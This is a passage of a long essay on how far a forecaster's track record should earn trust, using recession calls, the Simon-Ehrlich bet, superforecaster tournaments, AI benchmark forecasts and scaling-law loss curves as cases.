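An and colleagues think lack of information explains more of the failure to predict recessions than lack of incentives, because forecasters missed strong booms in the same way. The careful film forecaster behaves similarly. When recessions are rare and the early signs are weak, growth is the best single guess for next year, and someone who always guesses growth will miss nearly every recession without being foolish. The problem is asking for a single guess. An economist who gives a recession a 30 per cent chance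 can warn people without claiming that it will happen.

Jotto999 imagines a pundit who constantly warns of a recession but never gives a date, and who would therefore predict every recession. But a forecast that names the year can also earn undeserved credit. In an early 2019 survey of American business economists, 10 per cent expected a US recession to begin that year, 42 per cent in 2020 and 25 per cent in 2021, according to Bloomberg News' *Why are economists so bad at forecasting recessions?* (2019).

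A recession did begin in February 2020, so 42 per cent of those economists were right about the year. But the Covid-19 pandemic, which began after the survey, caused the recession, and it had nothing to do with their worries about the economy. Their correct forecast therefore does not prove that they understood the business cycle.

In October 2022, economists surveyed by the Wall Street Journal put the chance of a US recession within a year at 63 per cent on average, and a model run by Bloomberg's economists put it at 100 per cent. No recession came, and the economy grew by well over 2 per cent in 2023. This refuted the model's forecast, but the surveyed economists lost only some credibility, because an outcome with a 37 per cent chance is not unusual.

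When the economy grew in 2023, people who had forecast growth against the consensus could present themselves as bold and right. Some had good reasons, such as household savings and strong demand for workers. But someone who forecasts growth every year will be right in most years and will look bold whenever everyone else is gloomy, so permanent optimists need the same checking as alarmists.

### Nouriel Roubini before and after 2008

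Nouriel Roubini, an economist at New York University whom journalists nicknamed "Dr. Doom", is the person most famous for predicting the 2008 crisis. On 7 September 2006 he told an audience at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) that he saw "essentially a recession coming by next year" and thought it very likely. According to the excerpt in Unassuming Economist's *The Return of Dr. Doom*, he argued that the housing bust would spread to the whole economy, that consumers were close to a tipping point, and that interest rate cuts would not prevent a recession. The recession began in December 2007, just within the period he had forecast.

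Roubini's other forecasts from those years were mixed. The economics blogger skirchner (2009), in *The Merchants of Doom*, notes that he had long expected America's trade deficit to cause a dollar crisis and push up interest rates, which is not how the crisis unfolded. Roubini also forecast zero growth for the last quarter of 2006, and when growth was 3 per cent, he wrote in January 2007 that an outright recession was less likely. By September 2007, according to the IMF (2007) record of a second talk, he again expected a recession in America, though not a global one. Keohane lists several of his later forecasts that were wrong.

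| When | Roubini's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| September 2006 | US recession by 2007 | It began in December 2007 |
| 2006 | No US growth in the last quarter | Growth of 3% |
| September 2007 | US house prices to fall by at least 15 to 20% | They fell further |
| September 2007 | Slower world growth but no global recession | World output fell in 2009 |
| October 2008 | Governments would have to close markets for a week or two | Markets stayed open |
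| January 2009 | Oil below $40 a barrel all year | Just under $80 by December |
| March 2009 | S&P 500 share index to fall below 600 that year | It ended the year above 1,115 |
| September 2022 | Long, severe US recession, perhaps lasting all of 2023 | No recession |

From this list alone, Roubini looks like the overreactor. Several of his misses came just after the crisis, when he predicted that a bad situation would get much worse. But the table is also selective, since Keohane was writing about a prophet who is often wrong, which gave him good reason to collect errors.

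Other evidence is more favourable to Roubini. On a blog of the New York Fed, part of America's central bank, economists judged that analysts like him had assessed the risk of unlikely bad outcomes significantly more accurately before the crisis than the bank's own research staff or most professional forecasters. RealClearMarkets' *Why Do We Keep Paying for Econ. Forecasts?* (2011) praised his 2006 speech for its arguments, and suggested that it would have shed light on the dangerous connections within the financial system even if the recession had been milder.

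Roubini isn't a permanent pessimist either. Fortune (2024) reported that when investors panicked about the economy in August 2024, he dismissed their fears of a recession and joked that markets had predicted ten of the last three recessions. Even his critic had a poor record. When skirchner attacked him in 2009, a reader replied with the title of one of the blogger's own posts, "The US Recession that Isn't", from April 2008, when the recession was in its fifth month. skirchner answered that he had never claimed to have forecast the crisis, because he thought nobody could.

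The crisis arguably supported Roubini's account of how a housing bust would spread, because he described the sequence in advance and events largely followed it. It gave little support to his opinions about oil, shares or the dollar, which depended on other reasoning. It also doesn't show that he was a good forecaster in general. He was still worth listening to in 2006, because a bank that prepares for a crash that never comes loses much less than one that fails to prepare for a real one.

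A forecaster who was right once gets more invitations, better contacts and larger audiences, none of which shows that they were right for good reasons. Denrell, Liu and Maslach point out that success brings resources that make the next success easier for everyone, capable or not. In one of their examples, people who have already succeeded once succeed again 70 per cent of the time if they are capable and 59.5 per cent if they are not, so a second success is only 1.18 times as likely for the capable.

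Nouriel Roubini nevertheless uses his 2008 call as a credential. *Foresights*, on his website, lists the forecasts it counts as successes, including that one, alongside a 2025 forecast of a long boom driven by technology. It omits his forecasts about oil and the S&P 500, and his forecast of a recession in 2023. He may be right about the boom, but understanding how bad mortgages bring down banks is little help in judging how much AI and other new technologies will add to growth. The same objection applies to anyone who offers a correct call in 2008 as a reason to believe that AI is a bubble.

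### The bet on five metals

Sometimes we can estimate how lucky a success was by checking how often the same forecast would have come true at other times. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet against Paul Ehrlich, the biologist who had predicted mass famine. Simon thought human ingenuity would keep making raw materials cheaper, and Ehrlich thought a growing population would make them scarce. According to the environmental scientist Meadows, Simon let Ehrlich choose any resources and any future date.

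Ehrlich and two colleagues chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and notionally bought $200 worth of each. If the basket cost more than $1,000 ten years later, after inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if it cost less, Ehrlich's side would. By 1990 all five metals had fallen in price after inflation, and Ehrlich sent Simon $576.07. The story still appears in environmental economics textbooks, and some commentators treat it as proof that the world need not worry about running out of resources.

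Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, replayed the bet and concluded that it is better to be lucky than good. They used the prices of the five metals from 1900 to 2008 to simulate a ten-year bet starting in every possible year. Ehrlich would have won 61.6 per cent of these 99 bets, with an average gain of 12.8 per cent. He would also have won 59.5 per cent of the 84 possible bets lasting 25 years. The decade from 1980 was one of the 15 worst for him.

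These percentages are less reliable than they look. The 99 decades overlap (the one starting in 1950 shares nine years with the one starting in 1951), and only about ten separate decades fit into the period. Kiel and colleagues mention an earlier study which found that Simon would have won in five of the twentieth century's ten separate decades, and would also have won a single bet lasting the whole century. The average gain also depends heavily on the last few years. In a 2009 version that stopped at 2007, Kiel and colleagues put it at 10.5 per cent, and one more year of high prices raised it by more than 2 percentage points.

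Later work also found that chance played a large part. *Better lucky than good* (2022) treated the bet as a financial trade and considered only what each man could have known in 1980. It found that Ehrlich should have won more often than not if he had chosen his basket carefully. Lawn (2010), in *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet*, thought that neither man had shown skill, because prices show how scarce resources are relative to each other, not how scarce they are overall.

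The replay lets us put a limit on how much evidence Simon's victory could provide. On a simple third view, that metal prices go up and down much as they did throughout the century, Simon had a 38.4 per cent chance of winning. His victory can therefore favour another theory over this view by a factor of at most 2.6, even if that theory gave him a 100 per cent chance.

Ehrlich's theory fared worse. Suppose Simon had a 10 per cent chance of winning under Ehrlich's theory and 90 per cent under his own, and we start with equal confidence in all three views. After the bet, our confidence is 65 per cent in Simon's theory, 28 in the dull view and 7 in Ehrlich's. So Kiel and colleagues are right that the bet is a poor argument against environmental regulation, but calling Simon lucky is too easy on Ehrlich, who chose the metals and the date himself.

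People who lose a bet have a reason to call the winner lucky. Around the time Ehrlich paid up, the climate scientist James Hansen won $100 from a sceptic named Ellsaesser by betting that a record hot year was coming soon. 1990 was the hottest year on all three temperature measures they had agreed to use. "I think he lucked out," Ellsaesser said, adding that his opinion had not changed. If Hansen had merely been lucky, we would have expected temperatures to fall back, but every decade since then has been warmer than the one before.

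## What does a forecaster's track record tell us about their other claims?

Most people who heard Hansen and Ellsaesser disagree about the climate in 1990 could not have checked the physics, so they had to decide which man to trust. The philosopher Alvin Goldman called this the novice/2-expert problem in *Experts* (2001). He traced it to Plato, whose Socrates wondered whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one.

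Goldman found that most of the evidence a novice might use to choose between experts is weak. The novice can listen to the experts argue, but can't check most of their premises, and a practised debater may sound better informed than a better scientist. The novice can count how many other experts take each side, but a hundred followers who copy all of one expert's opinions add nothing to that expert's own. Credentials depend on the judgement of still more experts.

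Interests are easier to check. Goldman cites a review of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. In the AI debate, checking interests often doesn't help us choose between the two sides, because company leaders profit from optimism and some prominent critics make a living from criticism.

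Goldman thought that track records might be the novice's best evidence. But if a novice can't judge an expert's answers, it isn't obvious how they could judge the expert's past ones. Goldman replied that a statement can be beyond a novice at one time and obvious at another. In 2000, only someone who knew astronomy could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to tell. If someone repeatedly gets such statements right in advance, a novice can infer that they know something, without learning what it is.

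Some claims about AI are hard to judge at first and easy to check later. In 2021, only a specialist could sensibly judge whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but by the end of July 2025 anyone could look up the answer. Other claims, such as that AI systems don't really understand anything, may never become obvious. The claim that people will lose control of advanced AI may become obvious only when it is too late to act on it. So commentators build track records on benchmark scores, revenue and dates, then ask for trust on questions that are harder to check.

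### One list, two scores

Goldman's method also assumes that people can agree on whether a forecast came true. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who has published forecasts about technology since 1990, claims an accuracy of 86 per cent. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis broke this down as 115 correct predictions out of 147, plus another 12 that were "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two. Luu, who later scored the AI sceptic Ed Zitron in the same way, marked the list of predictions Diamandis had cited and put the accuracy at 7 per cent.

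The 12 near misses explain only 8 points of the difference. Most of the difference comes from judgments about what a prediction meant and whether events matched it. Luu thinks Kurzweil habitually "rounds up". In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and that within a decade it would be rising by more than a year every year, so people's remaining life expectancy would stop shrinking. Life expectancy actually rose by about 0.3 years per year worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. By 2016, Kurzweil had moved the date to 2029.

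Other scorers' ratings fell in between. *Assessing Kurzweil* found slightly more than 10 per cent of his predictions impossible to decide, and called him an "acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". It argued that even 30 per cent correct would be far above chance, because the predictions were not yes-or-no questions. Karnofsky, who made the second bet with Caplan, rated Kurzweil somewhere between "fine" and "mediocre". *Dan Luu on Futurist Predictions* defends some of Karnofsky's analysis and objects to how Luu evaluates track records in general.

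Even if everyone agreed on how to mark the forecasts, a hit rate would mean little unless we knew how hard the questions were. Luu gave Caplan 100 per cent, and explained that Caplan mostly takes the other side of bad bets and makes very conservative predictions. Suppose one person correctly forecasts ten events that everyone else thinks 95 per cent likely. Someone with no special knowledge would get all ten right about 60 per cent of the time. If another person forecasts ten events that everyone else thinks 5 per cent likely and gets three right, that is a much better record despite the 30 per cent hit rate, because someone with no special knowledge would do at least that well only about 1 per cent of the time.

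Forecasting tournaments avoid both problems because organizers write the questions carefully beforehand and ask everyone the same ones. They usually grade forecasts with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

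### How long a record has to be

Suppose one forecaster gets 70 per cent of yes-or-no questions right and another gets 60 per cent, and we have a record from one of them but don't know which. Each correct answer multiplies the odds that the record belongs to the better forecaster by 70/60, or 1.17, and each wrong answer multiplies them by 30/40, or 0.75. The better forecaster typically gets seven of ten questions right, and that record multiplies the odds by only 1.24.

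At a factor of 1.24 for about every ten questions, it takes about 140 questions to reach a Bayes factor of 20. Even then, there is about a 12 per cent chance that the record will favour the worse forecaster.

| Better forecaster | Weaker forecaster | Questions needed for a factor of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% right | 50% right | 8 |
| 80% right | 60% right | 33 |
| 70% right | 60% right | 139 |
| 65% right | 60% right | 566 |

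A short record is therefore enough to tell an excellent forecaster from someone tossing a coin, but not to rank two competent people, which is what readers usually want when two well-known commentators disagree. Stated probabilities help, because a forecaster who gives some events 90 per cent and others 55 reveals more with each answer than one who only says yes or no. But hardly any commentator on AI has 140 settled forecasts of any kind.

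### Twenty forecasts that amount to one

The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent, as coin tosses are, but questions about AI usually aren't. AI's performance at mathematics, programming and using a computer will probably beat expectations in all three if general progress is fast, and fall short in all three if it is slow.

In an extreme case, an expert and a guesser answer the same twenty questions, and the pace of progress settles all of them. The expert judges the pace correctly 80 per cent of the time, the guesser guesses it by tossing a coin, and each answers all twenty questions to match. If we meet one of them, who got all twenty right, and treat the hits as independent, the evidence favours the expert by a factor of 1.6 multiplied by itself twenty times, or about 12,000. But each person had only one thing to get right, so the true factor is 80/50, or 1.6. Our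 confidence that we have met the expert should rise from 50 per cent to 62.

In real cases, the questions share only some of their causes, so the results are partly correlated. If every pair of results has the same correlation *r*, then *n* results give as much information about a forecaster's average accuracy as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent results.

| Correlation between any two questions | What 20 questions are worth | What 1,000 questions are worth |
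|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

However long a forecaster's track record gets, it provides no more evidence than 1/*r* independent questions would, where *r* is the correlation between the questions. If *r* is 0.1, the limit is 10, but it takes 140 independent questions to tell a forecaster who is right 70 per cent of the time from one who is right 60 per cent of the time.

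Nobody seems to have measured this correlation for AI forecasts, but it is probably well above 0.1 for forecasts of benchmark scores over the same period. Epoch AI reviewed five benchmarks that people had forecast for 2025 and noted that AI models' scores on them tend to be correlated, perhaps because all five reflect one underlying "capability" factor.

The same reasoning applies to people who were wrong. Todd missed badly on FrontierMath, and also on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems, where he forecast 23 per cent by the end of 2026 and AI reached 53 per cent a year before that. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he traces both misses largely to his uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster trend would last. He therefore often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. The two misses are closer to one mistake than two, just as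 someone who got both benchmarks right by betting on the faster trend made about one good judgement.

When many questions depend on the same event, a forecaster can also come first by gambling. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine someone in 2023 answering many questions about American politics in 2025. The answers depend on who wins the presidential election, which looks like an even bet. A careful forecaster reflects that uncertainty in every answer, while a gambler picks a winner and answers as if the result were certain. If the election settled every question, the careful forecaster would have a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.25 whatever happened. The gambler would score either 0 or 1, for an average of 0.5. The gambler is much worse on average but still beats the careful forecaster half the time. If ten gamblers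 each pick a winner by tossing a coin, there is a 99.9 per cent chance that one of them will finish first.

Goldman's guru example raises the same problem, but with people instead of questions. If everyone in a camp learned their view of AI from the same few essays, the camp's hundred correct forecasts show that the essays were right about something, but they reveal very little about the hundred people who made them.

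### Does good judgement carry over?

Even a long record on independent questions is direct evidence of a forecaster's skill only on those questions. Whether we should believe their other claims depends on how strongly skill in one field correlates with skill in another.

From 1984, the psychologist Philip Tetlock spent two decades collecting forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reported that these forecasts were often only slightly more accurate than chance. On questions about events several years away, they were usually less accurate than simple rules that extended the current trend. The experts whom journalists consulted most often were less accurate than their less famous colleagues. People who explained everything with one big idea forecast worse than people who drew on many, but a single big idea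 is probably better suited to television. So readers who choose experts by fame may do worse than readers who choose at random.

Armstrong (1981), in *How Expert Are the Experts?*, had already warned businesspeople that the money they paid for expert forecasts was "poorly spent". Luu's review of futurists reached a similar conclusion to Tetlock's. The worst futurists applied a few favourite ideas, such as exponential growth or quantum mechanics, to every subject, while the best knew their subject deeply and habitually learned from their errors.

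Tetlock's next project was more encouraging. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for international events in a contest that began in 2011 and was funded by an American intelligence research agency. Tetlock's team called the top 2 per cent or so *superforecasters*. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) points out that this label depends on results, so it could have gone to people who were merely lucky. But if the rankings had been pure chance, about 2 per cent of one year's superforecasters would have reached the top group again the next year. According to *Superforecasting* (2015), by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, about 70 per cent did. Some of this may be because the organisers put the superforecasters together in teams, but a rate that high is hard to explain without a good deal of skill.

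In *The General Factor Of Correctness* (Slate Star Codex, 2015), Scott Alexander asked whether people who are right about one subject tend to be right about others, just as people who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on other kinds. Archaeologists once rejected the idea that people reached the Americas before the Clovis culture, but later accepted it. If being right is a general skill, should we look for economists who believed this early and buy the shares they recommend?

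He saw several difficulties. Anyone who always agrees with the experts will have an excellent record but teach us nothing, so we should score only the cases where someone disagreed with them. A link between fields might also hold only among people with poor judgment. People who believe in Bigfoot may well be worse than average at economics, but it doesn't follow that people who are better than average at archaeology are also better at economics.

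His own data were limited. In a survey of readers of the website Less Wrong, people with better calibration (a closer match between their stated probabilities and how often they were right) were more likely to believe in global warming, but the correlation was only 0.13. If skill in two fields were correlated that weakly, we would expect a forecaster two standard deviations above average in one, roughly the top 2 per cent, to be about a quarter of a standard deviation above average in the other, or at about the 60th percentile.

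Alexander also imagined two schools of economists whose theories the reader can't follow. Two thirds of one school and one third of the other had believed in the early settlement of the Americas. He asked how strongly this should favour the first school, and how the answer would change if its members had done better on nine out of ten disputes in archaeology, anthropology and history. The split on one dispute could easily be an accident, caused for example by a popular lecturer at a university where many of the school's members had studied. A better record across ten disputes is harder to explain that way, but it would still show only that the school attracts people of better judgement, who can share a bad theory.

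He noted that superforecasters had shown their advantage only on international affairs, and he wanted to see them try other subjects. Seven years later, many of them made forecasts about AI.

### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, biology and climate took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They made forecasts on 172 questions about threats to humanity and tried to change one another's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had been resolved, and the organisers published the scores in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

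Both groups expected AI to progress much more slowly than it did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probabilities they gave to the actual outcomes. MATH is a set of competition problems, MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, and QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long passages.

| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters | Bayes factor |
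|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

If the four results were independent, we could multiply the factors and get about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts. But if the pace of AI progress settled all four, a pace fast enough to produce the least expected result, the gold medal, would also have produced the other three. The probability of all four would then equal the probability of the medal alone, and the factor would be 3.7. The true factor is probably between these numbers, and much nearer to the lower one.

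The superforecasters were more accurate than the experts on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, the experts expected $3.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. They expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, the experts expected 0.60 million, and the actual amount was 0.01 million. The experts on AI and on climate were different people, but both groups expected more from technology than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Whether someone concluded that experts or superforecasters forecast better might therefore have depended on which results they saw.

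Across all 38 questions, the experts did about as well in their own fields as the superforecasters. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Well-educated members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Yet individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, forecasting no change and extending the current trend. Many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which gave forecasters little chance to do better than a simple rule. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation.

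In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent and the chance of human extinction at 6 per cent, while the median superforecaster gave 9 and 1 per cent. The organisers had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose views on the distant future to trust, but all the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk were close to zero.

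This result rules out a strong link but not a weak one. With 169 people, a correlation has to be about 0.15 before it can be distinguished from chance. A score based on 38 questions also contains a lot of luck, which makes any real link look smaller than it is. Still, the superforecasters and the experts had equally good records in the same tournament, yet the experts' figure was six times the superforecasters' 1 per cent. Anyone who cites one group's record as a reason to accept its figure has to explain why the other group's figure was so different.

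### Fast benchmarks and slow worldviews

Epoch AI's review covers a different group. Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of the year. The organisers had recruited them mainly through posts on X and a monthly newsletter. Half of the forecasters expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three quarters saw more than a 10 per cent chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

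| | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
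| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters' record is good on benchmarks and poor on everything else. The last two misses were in opposite directions. AI companies earned almost twice as much as forecast, while public concern was about a third of the forecast level. Together, these questions are more informative than five benchmarks would be, because no single view about the pace of AI would have got them all right.

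The forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected it later. Someone can expect scores to rise quickly and still expect human-level AI to take decades, because they think the benchmarks measure little of what workers do. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who expects AI to take several decades to reach that level. They disagree mainly about how much the benchmarks mean, so accurate benchmark forecasts can't settle their dispute.

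In October 2026, Todd scored forecasts by superforecasters, the public, AI experts and the heads of AI companies, and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion by July. Experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd himself had given AI a 7 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027.

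Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised within six months took six to eighteen months to arrive. That is a respectable record for people with an obvious incentive to be optimistic. But it covers only one stretch of fast progress, so it gives us roughly one observation about their judgement.

Which group is more accurate also varies. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes contests that the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021, in which professional forecasters predicted AI scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. Their predictions were far too low the first time and too low again in the follow-up, but AI experts' predictions were even lower. In the 2022 tournament, the experts were more accurate than the superforecasters. Both groups' forecasts were too low in the contests and the tournament, and that is more useful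 to know than which group did better.

The superforecasters' trouble with AI may come from the habits that made them superforecasters. They tend to start from how often things of a given kind happen and adjust cautiously. This works well for predicting whether a government will fall this year, because most don't, but badly for something that keeps doubling. Todd made a similar mistake when he underestimated how much benchmark scores would rise with steady progress on a logarithmic scale, where going from 2 to 4 per cent is as big a step as going from 10 to 20. He says he corrected this by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved.

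### Forecasters that can answer any number of questions

It is hard to measure how quickly people's forecasting skill declines as they move from one kind of question to another, because they only have time to answer so many. AI systems don't have that limit, and in 2026 they became good enough at forecasting to make the experiment worthwhile.

In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's test. A system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the median superforecast on questions taken from prediction markets, which had been harder for AI. That summer the forecasting site Metaculus ran a separate contest between ten of its professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals had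 won by 20 points per question a year earlier. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that this time they won by 0.26, well within chance, although four of the ten still beat every individual system.

de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, dropped his view of a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people. The company Good Judgment, which sells the work of superforecasters, was less impressed. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human scores came from a single exercise in 2024, so the AI systems were competing with a snapshot. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, superforecasters added that many questions concern weather, sport or finance, where a machine's access to data is a great advantage, and that with new systems entering every two weeks, one would eventually pass the mark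 by luck. These are fair objections to the July result. The Metaculus contest answers the first of them, because there the professionals and the machines were competing in the same season.

It remains unclear how far the skill extends. Paleka and colleagues warned that forecasting sites choose questions that competitive forecasters find interesting, and that a test needs questions that settle quickly. They found little evidence that good results on such tests carry over to forecasting in general. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes a test that researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute ran about a year earlier. AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how a Democratic victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash, than on ordinary ones.

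Questions about cause and effect are even harder, because we see only one version of history. The institute is therefore testing the systems on *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and watch what follows. They can use it to measure how much accuracy a forecaster loses in going from "will this happen?" to "what would this cause?" People take roughly the same step when they go from a benchmark forecast to a view about what AI will do to the world.

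Forecasters also do worse at predicting AI progress. Alexander calls this a "forecasting anomaly", because methods that work in other fields keep underestimating how fast AI will improve. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, not long before it apparently solved one. Some experts don't think there is an anomaly to explain. They have a point, because if one unexpectedly fast trend caused most of the misses, forecasters have made far fewer independent mistakes than the number of misses suggests. But the misses go back to 2021, and forecasters who knew about the earlier ones still underestimated progress.

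## Has AI progress confirmed the scaling hypothesis?

Forecasters who started from base rates kept underestimating AI, and people who had bet on scale often did better. Many of the latter conclude that events have confirmed the scaling hypothesis. But people use that name for at least three claims: that a model's errors in predicting text shrink in a regular way as its training run grows, that better prediction brings general ability, and that scale is all anyone needs. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the other two.

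### The power laws of 2020

In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. In the first stage of training, called *pretraining*, a language model learns to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word, across a huge body of text. The *loss* measures how badly it predicts.

In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) explains how to calculate a model's loss, using the example sentence "I really like chocolate". We give the model the first three words, look up the probability it gave to "chocolate", and take the negative natural logarithm. A probability of 40 per cent gives 0.92, and 50 per cent gives 0.69. The loss, also known as log-perplexity, is the average of these values over every token in a text.

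Kaplan's team trained models of many sizes and found that the loss, L, followed a power law as the computing power, C, increased:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

C is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run, and C₀ is a constant the team estimated from its results. Similar formulas held for the number of adjustable parameters in the model, with an exponent of 0.076, and for the amount of training text, with 0.095.

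With an exponent of 0.05, ten times as much computing power cuts the loss by only 11 per cent, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much. The formula was also a forecast, because anyone could extend the line to training runs far larger than OpenAI had tried. People who doubted the forecast expected the line to flatten.

The formula covers only how well a model predicts text similar to its training text. It sets no lower limit above zero on the loss, although no model can reach zero because some text is unpredictable. It does not predict what a model with a given loss will be able to do. It also leaves out what developers do to a model after pretraining, which mattered little in 2020 but matters a great deal now.

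### The Chinchilla correction

In March 2022, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, revised the 2020 scaling laws. Those laws implied that a developer with ten times as much computing power should make the model about 5.4 times as large and train it on only 1.9 times as much text. After training more than 400 models, Hoffmann's team concluded that the developer should multiply both by about 3.2.

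The team then trained a new model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, using roughly the same computing power. Chinchilla beat Gopher on most tests. In the table accompanying Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Chinchilla scores 111 and Gopher 104 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, but their uncertainty ranges overlap.

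Part of the 2020 error came from an auxiliary assumption. Kaplan's team had not adjusted the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, to the length of the training run. Hoffmann's team fitted a new formula with separate terms for the number of parameters, N, and the number of tokens, D:

L = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

E is the floor that the 2020 formula lacked, and A and B are constants.

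Lakatos would probably have called this revision progressive, because Hoffmann's team used its results from the 400 models to choose the proportions of a much larger model, which then performed as the team expected. Fitting a formula to the 400 models and stopping there would have been accommodation. The revision also left intact the idea that loss falls smoothly and predictably with scale, changing only the advice on how to allocate computing power.

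### Has the loss kept falling?

Companies rarely publish their models' losses, so for years outsiders could only guess whether the trend had continued. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI measured its models on a fixed sample of its own code that they had not seen in training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. The typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token therefore rose from 37 per cent to 40 and then to 47.

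Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who led the 2020 work, responded on 4 December with a loss curve for Anthropic's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Each company tests on its own code, so the two sets of losses aren't directly comparable, but both fall over time.

Anyone who expected the loss to stop falling was wrong, but it fell unevenly. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which several sceptics took for the end of scaling. It then dropped steeply. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for the evaluation organisation METR that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

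The 2020 formula converts those speeds into computing power. If the loss starts at 0.9, a fall of 0.022 takes about 1.6 times as much computing power, and a fall of 0.156 takes about 45 times as much. These figures are rough, because Kaplan's team measured the formula's exponent on web text, not code, and a floor on the loss would raise both numbers. But the largest training runs have typically grown four- or fivefold a year. If OpenAI's runs grew at about that rate in 2026, something else produced much of the larger fall.

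In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem in early 2026. The company could then apply two years of accumulated research at once and use computing power it had not yet exploited. If so, the kink in the curve shows OpenAI catching up with a trend it had fallen behind. The kink could also be a measurement artefact. The philosopher Toby Ord worries about this, and OpenAI admits that its test sample is small, but Mowshowitz thinks an artefact is possible but unlikely.

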